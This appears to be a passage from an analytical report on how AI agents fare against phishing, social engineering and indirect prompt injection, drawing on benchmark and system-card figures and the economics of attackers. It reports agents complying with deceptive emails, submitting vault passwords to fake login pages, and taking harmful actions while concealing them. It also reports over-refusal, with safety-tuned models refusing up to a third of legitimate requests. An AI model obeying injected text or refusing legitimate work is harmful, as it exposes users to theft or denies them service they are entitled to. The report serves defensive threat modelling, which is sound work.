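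Wu and colleagues also varied the wording of one extra step in a course registration. With no persuasion technique, 55.0% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 78.4% when the page presented the step as part of registering for the same course, and 48.4% when it named a different course.

Wu and colleagues did not optimise these attacks. They generated the deceptive text in batches from fixed categories and did not revise it in response to the agents' behaviour. On copies of real websites, the success rate was 12.4% lower, mainly because the agents struggled with more complicated pages. An attacker would have needed very little effort to exploit these agents, so the failure of old spam against newer models doesn't show that low-effort attacks generally fail.

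### What it costs to copy a recipe

Tan and colleagues also tested the shared recipe on nine agents that they had not used in the optimisation. Four of them, mostly small or older models, detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max). The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 10 of 11.

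Some of the better results came with many false alarms. Opus 4.8 took one of the four "safe" actions on all 11 phishing emails in that batch, but also on all 9 harmless ones. Archiving a harmless email such as a meeting reminder may be sensible, but the model also reported 4 of the 9 as phishing. It reported none of the harmless emails from another recipe, so the false alarms depended heavily on the batch.

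The weaker agents complied with most phishing emails written from a recipe that optimisation had hardly changed. The recipe optimised against Claude Sonnet 5 differed from the starting recipe mainly by one added sentence, which advised tying the request to work the recipient already expected. It failed against Sonnet 5, but Qwen-Max complied with 10 of 12 resulting emails and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with 7 of 12. Tan and colleagues did not try the starting recipe on these agents, so even the extra sentence may have been unnecessary.

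Finding a good recipe is cheap too. In each search, the agent saw about 20 emails in each of 25 rounds, or 500 at most. Even at $1 per email, a made-up and very generous figure, the search would cost $500. For a mailing of a million emails, that adds $0.0005 per email, the same as the hypothetical mass mailer spent on sending each one.

The next criminal wouldn't have to pay even that, because Tan and colleagues published the recipes. They withheld only the emails, and they acknowledge that a determined person could use the recipes to produce similar ones. A published recipe is like the optimised wording sold to a mass mailer in the earlier invented example, except that it is free, so a threat model should include generic attackers who use it.

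A copied recipe is less certain to work as well in a mass mailing. The test emails refer to meetings, projects and support tickets that never existed, and the agents had no mailbox or calendar to search. A real assistant could search for the ticket and find nothing. An email about a real project that the attacker had researched would pass that check, so tailoring may matter more in practice than in this experiment.

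### Longer tasks and conversations

The agents in AgentPhishing only chose an action and drafted a reply, and each attack was a single message. An agent that carries out its actions may fail in ways this setup misses. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a test in which agents carry out office tasks over several steps with a simulated inbox, browser and password vault. 1Password, which sells a password manager, ran the test without real credentials or emails.

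In one of the 30 scenarios, a shared document led to a fake login page. Claude Opus 4.6 opened the link, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it. It warned the user that the address was fake only after it had submitted the password.

Opus 4.6 still had the best average safety score of the eight models, at 92%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, at 35%. Across three runs of every scenario, the models made 287 critical failures in 720 attempts. Some of these failures involved no attacker. For example, every model failed a scenario in which the user asked it to forward a colleague's meeting notes that contained passwords. SCAM therefore measures general carelessness with secrets as well as resistance to fraud.

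In a conversation, an attacker can also adapt to what the agent says. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model conversed with the agent and changed tactics after a refusal. People designed the 320 tasks from real fraud cases, spending about an hour on each. Attacks using these tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small model, compared with 31.3% for the best set of tasks designed by a language model. The models that designed tasks received only a topic and a difficulty level, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

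*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion test, added forged documents, images and websites, and varied how much the attacker knew about the user. Attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time when the attacker knew little, and 19.9% when the attacker knew a lot and the agent had fewer ways to check the story. When accomplices were also ready to confirm the lie, the rate rose to 27.4%. Several things changed between these levels, so the figures don't isolate the effect of researching the victim, but research alone seems to have helped less than controlling the people the agent might ask.

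GPT-5.6 never complied in AgentPhishing, but GPT-5.6-Sol lost money or data in 34.5% of the attacks in the multimodal test. These may be different versions of the model, and the two tests used different requests. Even so, a good score on single emails is weak evidence that an agent will resist a patient fraudster.

### The same model with different instructions

An agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. A language model wrote the emails, but the phishing emails contained real malicious links. For each email, the tested model decided whether to proceed with the link or block it.

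GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails with a prompt that put security first, and 97% with a different prompt. Across all 11 models, an average of 7% got through with the security prompt and 55% with one that described a busy boss who valued efficiency. A company might describe a boss this way without thinking about phishing.

The security prompt was hardly usable, though, because it made the models block 57% of legitimate emails on average. Litvak therefore wrote a more specific prompt that told the model to check whether the link led to the same domain as the sender's address. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of phishing emails and only 3.8% of legitimate ones.

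An attacker can get around this rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell to 30.1% on 73 emails of this kind. If a mass mailer needed 100 such domains (an invented number), the $1,000 cost would be covered by four extra victims at $300 each. With this prompt, an attacker could get past the agent for a small expense and without any testing.

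The low rate of false alarms was also misleading. In 98.4% of Litvak's legitimate emails, the sender and the link had the same domain, but real colleagues often send links to file-sharing or meeting services. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to other domains.

General safety advice can work better. When 1Password gave the models in SCAM a document of about 1,200 words on how to recognise threats, critical failures fell from 287 to 10. The document does not mention any of the scenarios, but 1Password wrote both. Meller does not report testing whether the document also made the models refuse legitimate requests more often.

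Other tests suggest that agents that resist attacks might also refuse legitimate requests. *SEA*, by He and colleagues, reports that adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4 cut successful attacks on the Chinese-language tasks from 18.1% to 0.6%, but raised refusals of legitimate requests from 45% to 55%. In He and colleagues' multimodal test, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 7.1%, but refused 32.1% of legitimate requests even though checks had confirmed them.

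If the invoice assistant refused legitimate invoices at that rate, a company that received 1,000 legitimate invoices a month (an invented figure) would have to handle 321 by hand. Its staff might well respond by telling the assistant to be more efficient, and the results of a test run with the original instructions would then no longer apply to the agent they were using.

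## Measuring prompt injection as the attacker's effort rises

The optimised phishing emails in AgentPhishing relied on lies and contained no hidden instructions. For indirect prompt injection, some of the most detailed figures come from system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that AI developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 1, is especially useful because it reports results for the same model against attackers who made very different amounts of effort. Attacks reused from public competitions succeeded in about 0.1% of attempts, while an attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 56.87%.

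Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. The figures below therefore show how results change with the attacker, but they don't describe Anthropic's current products.

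| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Scenarios | How the attacker prepared | Success per attempt | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused competition attacks | 37 | People wrote them against other models | 0.1% | Not reported |
| First coding attacker | 40 | Trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Stronger coding attacker | 40 | Trained for longer on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
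| Computer-use attacker | 14 | Optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser attacks | 110 | Professionals developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

In most rows, the added safeguards are probes, which inspect what the agent reads through its tools and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser row, the safeguards also include a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

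The scenarios and the kind of attacker both change between the first row and the second, so the first three rows don't form a single curve of success against effort. The computer-use row doesn't fit such a curve at all, because its attacker was optimised on the test itself and still succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts.

### Where the reused attacks came from

The reused attacks come from a series of public competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully the competition that CAISI wrote about, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Not counting duplicates, the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts in three weeks, an average of 585 each. That is about as much rehearsal as the attacker did in the invented invoice example, although a few skilled people had a disproportionate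 effect on the results.

Each scenario started partway through a harmless task, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote the text for one piece of outside content. The attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen.

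Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. The prize money comes to less than $5 per success, but the time participants spent was worth more than that.

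Two features of the scoring make these rates lower than a company might expect. One is that an attack counts as successful only if the model also hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but passed the concealment test in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 passed it in 23.7% of the attempts in which it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in about 2% of all attempts, four times its headline rate. If a company's assistant paid a criminal and then reported the payment, the company might still be able to recall the money, but it would count the payment as a successful attack.

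Every rough draft also counts as an attempt, and finished attacks work much more often. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models, including those the attacks had originally worked on. They succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

Attacks found against strong models also transferred better. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks against a weak model will therefore learn little about a strong one. A criminal might find it worth the extra work to develop an attack against the most resistant model, since the resulting text would work on many other agents.

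### Old attacks on new models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition, one in late 2025 and five between early 2026 and August. For the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models.

Nobody had adjusted these attacks to Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions because participants often tailored attacks to them, which makes those models look worse than ones that weren't targets. On the scale used here, the attack texts are optimised, but against other agents, and copying one takes almost no effort. The closest criminal equivalent is a mass mailer who buys tested wording from someone else. These attacks are still much more refined than most injections researchers have found on the web.

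Single prompt injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which the card rounds to 0.1%. With only five successes, the true rate could easily be half or double the measured one. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 1.0%. Most of the successes came in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in those scenarios, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

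Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection probes, while the other models, as far as Anthropic knows, may have had extra safeguards. Claude's lead on these attacks is therefore unlikely to come from better filters around the model.

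The results also depend on which attacks are in the set. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Gray Swan had begun testing with some of the product's filters switched on. The success rate in browser tests also rose. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in July, but on September's set of 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off.

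Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may handle familiar attacks well and fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues had similarly found that most of the published defences they tested failed once an attacker adapted to them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that its latest models do so well on them that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI responded by training its own automated attacker.

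### An attacker that has practised on the test

Anthropic's coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models in the same scenarios. It made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With probes, those figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

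Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and in 38 scenarios. With probes in place, it succeeded in only 12.80% of attempts, but still in 36 scenarios. The probes cut the success rate by more than three quarters, but an attacker who could keep trying could still succeed in almost every scenario.

Both figures combine results from Fable 5.1 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so neither measures Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic uses filters to check for dangerous requests, such as those about hacking, and when a filter flags one, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, and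 every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks it handled.

Those zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks too, because the requests the filter let through may have contained weaker attacks or belonged to easier scenarios. Four of the five successful attacks on the competition benchmark were against Fable 5.1 itself, as were one of the two in the computer-use test and 8 of the 29 in the browser test. A user whose files an agent sends to a stranger is harmed whichever model was answering, so the combined rate describes the product better than the zeros, which cover only part of it.

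If the 64% of requests that reached Opus 4.8 produced all of the successes, and 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, then the stronger attacker beat that older model about 89% of the time (56.87/64). The first attacker beat it 9.77% of the time in the same 40 scenarios, so more training for the attacker raised the success rate about ninefold. This increase is approximate because the mix of requests that reached Opus 4.8 differed between the two tests, but it isolates the effect of effort better than anything in the first table.

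### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails once can often try again, so testers also report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

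For Opus 5 on the competition benchmark, p is 0.4%. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.996^15, or 5.8%, while the card reports 4.8%. Earlier Claude models had larger gaps between the two figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

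| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, competition benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, competition benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

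A likely explanation for the gap for Opus 5 is that p differs between scenarios. Later attempts then add little, because the first few usually succeed where the agent is weak, and even many achieve very little where it is strong. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. A reported 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, which would give predictions between 5.1% and 6.5%, all above 4.8%.

Suppose an agent faces 100 scenarios, and it gives way to 20% of attempts in two of them and never in the other 98. The average is 0.4%, the same as for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding in each of the two weak scenarios and no chance in the rest, so the overall success rate is about 1.9%, compared with 5.8% from the formula. It can't exceed 2%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Whenever p varies between scenarios, the true rate is lower than the formula's. Opus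 5's 4.8% is much closer to 5.8% than to 1.9%, so its weaknesses on the benchmark were probably spread over more scenarios than in this example.

The Opus 4.6 result looks like an extreme case of the same thing. A rate of 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's current computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, the attacker broke 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts on each of the other three. The first coding attacker's results on Fable 5.1 show a similar pattern. At 9.26% per attempt, the formula predicts that 200 attempts on each scenario would break all 40, but the attacker failed to break nine.

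Another reason for caution about the benchmark figures is that the success rates over individual runs are roughly twice the 0.6% given for a single attempt. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of runs when the older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. The 0.6% may be an average that weights each scenario equally, regardless of how many attacks it contains, but the card does not explain the difference. Using 1.13% or 1.43% in the formula would widen the gap further.

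Somebody buying an agent most needs to know the risk in their own workflow, which these averages don't show. The company with the invoice assistant has one workflow, which may be like one of the nine scenarios that held out or like one of the 31 that didn't. The chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts could be close to zero or close to certainty, and the company would have to test its own workflow to find out which.

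Sending one text to many agents requires a different calculation from trying many texts on one agent. If a text has a 0.4% chance of working on each of 1,000 inboxes, the attacker will average four successes per mailing, whether or not the results are independent. Independence affects only how much that number varies from one mailing to the next. If the inboxes all use the same assistant with the same settings, most mailings might fail almost everywhere and an occasional one might succeed in hundreds of inboxes. Anthropic similarly warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

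### Rankings that change with the attacker

In Anthropic's results, how models compare depends on the strength of the attacker, so a buyer can't choose between them using just any reasonable test. All the figures in this table are for models with extended thinking switched on, meaning they reason in writing before they act.

| Success per attempt | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
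| First coding attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Stronger coding attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Stronger coding attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Computer-use attacker | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser attacks | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Against the first coding attacker, Opus 5's failure rate is less than a third of Fable 5.1's. Against the stronger attacker in the same scenarios, Opus 5 has the worst result of the four models.

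The fallback to Opus 4.8 accounts for much of this. In the first test, the filters sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to that weaker model but only 57% of Opus 5's, so Fable 5.1 looked worse. In the second, they sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 resisted all the attacks it handled itself, while some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. A ranking of these products therefore partly depends on how their filters react to a particular attacker's texts.

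Probes change the order again. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Sonnet 5. Without probes, Sonnet 5 is clearly the most resistant of the four models to the stronger attacker, but with them Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead. Customers use the products with safeguards, so the comparison with probes is more relevant to them, provided that their own setup includes the probes.

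The effect of a single setting can depend on the attacker. With thinking switched off, Sonnet 5 did slightly better against the first coding attacker (0.15% instead of 0.3%), a difference of about a dozen attempts in 8,000. Against the stronger attacker, it did twice as badly with thinking off, at 40.30%. A developer who had only the first result might have concluded that thinking makes no difference to security.

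Some of the other differences are too small to rank the models by. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded five times against Opus 5 (0.18%) and twice against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), a difference Anthropic says is indistinguishable from noise. All five successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came in separate scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore has a known weakness in more scenarios, even though a smaller share of attempts against it succeeded.

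Comparing figures from different developers is harder still. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an OpenAI figure that corresponds to a failure rate of 2.87%. That is between Fable 5.1's rates of 0.1% and 9.26%, but comparing them is meaningful only if the attacks and the number of attempts were similar.

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 test runs of an agent system from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers scored the runs by two methods, which gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%. But the rate of partial compliance was 2.0% by one method and 7.3% by the other. If partial compliance also counts as a successful attack, the total is just under 8% by one method and nearly 13% by the other.

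### What the test attackers know

Anthropic argues that its coding and computer-use attackers, unlike real ones, can usually practise directly on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. A real attacker normally doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and every failed attempt raises the risk of detection. Anthropic describes the stronger coding attacker as a "highly permissive threat model" and a useful stress test, and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

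The company has an interest in reading a 56.87% failure rate this way, but the argument about unknown scenarios is good. The attacker in AutoDojo also faced unknown scenarios, whereas participants in Gray Swan's competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the competition's results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message.

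The competition's percentages count thousands of failed drafts, so calling them an upper bound is too strong. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 4.7% of the very strong attacks in the older benchmark. An attacker who discards failed drafts in private and sends only the best one should expect a success rate closer to 4.7%, even without knowing any more about the victim.

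Private rehearsal also weakens Anthropic's argument about detection, because victims can't see it. The agent's developer might, if it monitors accounts for this kind of testing. Rehearsal works best on agents that many people use with the standard settings and on common tasks, such as reviewing a proposed code change. A company that has built an unusual workflow around its agent is harder to rehearse against, unless the attacker knows someone who works there.

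## Judging whether past crime predicts attacks on agents

Fraud and breach reports describe attackers who chose their methods based on what attacks cost at the time, mostly to get past people and spam filters. If attacking agents costs less or earns more than attacking people did, criminals may put much more effort into it than those reports suggest. They may also put in less, because many agents can do little that a thief would want and people are still easy to deceive.

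### One attack, many copies of the victim

An attacker can rent a model that serves as a rough copy of an AI agent and try 500 wordings on it. Many companies build their agents on the same few models, so a wording that works in rehearsal has a fair chance of working on strangers' agents too. A criminal who wants to fool accounts clerks can't rehearse this way, and a lie that fools one clerk is a much poorer guide to what will fool the next.

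Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse mathematically how risk grows when many agents are built on one model. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. A bank can usually spread its risk by lending to more borrowers, because they rarely all fail together. Adding more agents built on the same model doesn't spread the risk, because a weakness in the model affects them all. If the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents and the cost of the attack stays the same, each new agent makes the group a more attractive target. The paper explains why the danger would grow, but its numbers are only illustrative, so it doesn't show how large the danger is.

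An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, works on 1% of agents and earns $50 per success. Ignoring the small cost of sending it, the profit formula from earlier gives a break-even point of

N = F/(p·v) = 20,000/(0.01 × 50) = 40,000 agents.

If development costs only $500, the attack breaks even at 1,000 agents. The $500 is the generous upper estimate given earlier for the search in AgentPhishing. That search made some agents fail badly but had almost no success against two of the six. So $500 may be realistic for attacking a weak model, but even $20,000 might not be enough to reach a 1% success rate against a strong one.

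Past crime includes attacks that reached many victims through something they shared. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a software supplier, up from 30% a year earlier. In one campaign, intruders stole digital keys from the makers of Salesloft Drift, a sales add-on, and used them to take data from its customers' accounts on Salesforce, a separate service. Criminals have also started to attack the software components that AI systems rely on, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Shared models extend this pattern to email fraud, where criminals previously had to persuade each victim separately.

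### What raises the break-even point

The calculation assumes that all agents using a model are about equally vulnerable, that each can pay out $50, and that the attacker keeps all of it. Probably none of these is exactly true. The next table changes one assumption at a time. All its figures are invented except the $3 price, which comes from the payment scam that Zscaler found.

| Change to the example | Average income per agent reached | Agents needed if development costs $20,000 | Agents needed if it costs $500 |
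|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| The attack can work on only a quarter of agents | $0.125 | 160,000 | 4,000 |
| Helpers who move the money keep half | $0.25 | 80,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents can pay no more than $3 | $0.03 | about 667,000 | about 16,700 |

Agents that share a model can still differ in their instructions, tools and filters. Litvak's test showed how much the instructions alone can matter. Nagaraj and Lee also find that variety helps when it stops an attack from transferring, because it limits how far trouble can spread between agents. But variety doesn't remove a weakness in the shared model, so two companies that use the same model with different instructions are only partly independent.

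A low spending limit makes the largest difference in the table, at least for theft by direct payment. It does much less against an instruction to forward a file or to queue a fake invoice for staff to pay, as in the October invoice campaign.

Moving the money is harder when it arrives in many small amounts. To recover $20,000 at $50 a time, the attacker needs 400 payments, and any of the payers may complain to a bank. Herley's point that money mules are scarce also applies. An attacker who steals data avoids this problem but has to find a buyer.

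Detection matters because sending one text to many agents gives the defender many chances to notice it. Suppose the company that runs the agents recognises the text and blocks it everywhere after it has reached 10,000 of them. With the original figures, the attacker has earned $5,000 by then, so they lose $15,000 if development cost $20,000 but make $4,500 if it cost $500. Cheaper development therefore gives the defender less time. To make the $500 attack unprofitable, the company would have to block the text before it reached the break-even point of 1,000 agents.

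This works only if somebody can see attempts across many customers. A company that runs its own agent may see a single odd email and have no way of knowing that thousands of others received it.

### What AI has changed for criminals so far

Development costs matter so much that it would help to know how far AI has already reduced them. Most of the available evidence concerns criminals who use AI against people and ordinary software. It can show whether attacks are getting cheaper to prepare, but not how many target agents.

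IC3's annual report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and almost $893 million in losses. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The mean loss per AI-related complaint is about $39,900, nearly twice the mean for all complaints.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI losses. These scams cost victims a great deal with or without AI, so the FBI's figures don't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. AI-related complaints make up 7.3% of all losses to investment fraud and 2.1% of all other losses.

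The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. They cover complaints that mention AI, and a victim who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. A fake video of a celebrity is easier to recognise, at least afterwards. The figures therefore probably capture conspicuous uses of AI much better than routine ones, such as drafting messages, translating them and researching victims. These routine uses are the most likely to reduce the effort an ordinary attack takes.

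Verizon used data from Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers matched each one's requests to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. The typical technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that appeared in at most one such program or tool. Verizon concludes that AI so far mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know.

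That conclusion is reasonable, but the method was likely to favour it. Verizon could count a technique only if the catalogue contained it, so a completely new technique could not appear as new. The data also include only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its own products, and those who used AI in original ways may have been harder to catch.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into an organisation, but its share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful. Even if that is right, AI could be reducing the work it takes. A criminal who needs a day instead of a week to get the same number of victims has gained a lot, but the breach figures wouldn't show it. The number of phishing breaches could also have risen while their share stayed the same, if other kinds of breach rose at a similar rate.

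Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report a larger change in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which uses a closely related set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They note that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the rise must be a shift from low to medium scores, because fewer than 1% of the attackers in Verizon's version of the data were rated high or critical.

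Their results on skill are more useful for a threat model. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A tester therefore can't assume that only experts will attempt the more technical attacks. Attackers who lack the skills can also try to hire or team up with AI specialists, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a rise in such offers from criminals since January 2026.

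There is at least one good example of AI helping criminals with something new. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, with high confidence. The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims, though it worked only with a valid login, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Axios (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026) that for every such case "there are probably many more out there", which is plausible but only a guess.

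Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers kept using old exploits as long as a new one cost more than it would bring in. If AI makes new exploits cheap, attackers who are just as reluctant to do unnecessary work will replace old ones sooner. Allodi and colleagues' 800-day figure would then be a poor forecast, even if they are right about attackers' motives.

AI can also reduce the cost of tailoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers ask models to map the staff of large companies' finance departments and their relationships with outside firms. In the earlier example, research at $200 per firm made tailored fraud too expensive for a mass mailer. At $0.20 per firm (also invented), researching a million recipients would cost $200,000, but researching 5,000 chosen ones would cost $1,000. More of the attacks that reach an agent may therefore mention real suppliers and real projects,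 unlike the emails in AgentPhishing.

Developers may also struggle to notice an attacker privately testing hundreds of hostile wordings on their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a trade in anonymous access to leading models, with accounts that attackers create automatically and replace when they lose them. Some attackers also exploit free trials, so the developer pays for part of the testing.

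All of this evidence is somewhat old. Verizon's breach data stop in October 2025, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* points out that they predate Anthropic's Mythos model, which is much better at finding flaws in software. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by the time it was published.

### How long research takes to reach criminals

When researchers publish an attack, criminals have less development work to do. The delay before criminals use a published attack is therefore a rough guide to how soon today's test attacks could appear in real inboxes.

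Attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws very soon after they become known. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time attackers take to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. This is compatible with the many old flaws in Verizon's data, since attackers can adopt new exploits quickly and keep using old ones that still work.

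Prompt injection has spread more slowly, although nobody seems to have measured the delay properly. By February 2026, Google had seen little use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, which had then been public for about two to fourteen months. By July, criminals were selling tools that hid instructions in emails and documents using methods researchers had already suggested. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that Proofpoint had still found no attacks using them. The invoice campaign with its hidden instruction followed in October, but Trent's account does not connect it to those tools.

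Criminals already know how to make money from a break-in, and this explains the difference better than technical difficulty does, because copying a published prompt is easier than writing a software exploit. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* speculates that criminals have too little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well, and expects more of them to attack AI systems as more of these systems become worth attacking.

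Google reasons similarly that attackers weigh effort against reward. Injections used to be hard to write and of little use, because even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers are using AI to automate their work, which reduces the effort required. Google therefore expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated. The 32% rise it found in malicious web injections weakly supports this, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

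If the delay comes from a lack of incentive, it could shrink quickly, and two years with few attacks would be poor evidence about the third. A company that gives its assistant authority over larger payments immediately raises the attacker's reward, and the published attacks are already available to anyone.

### Attackers who change their methods

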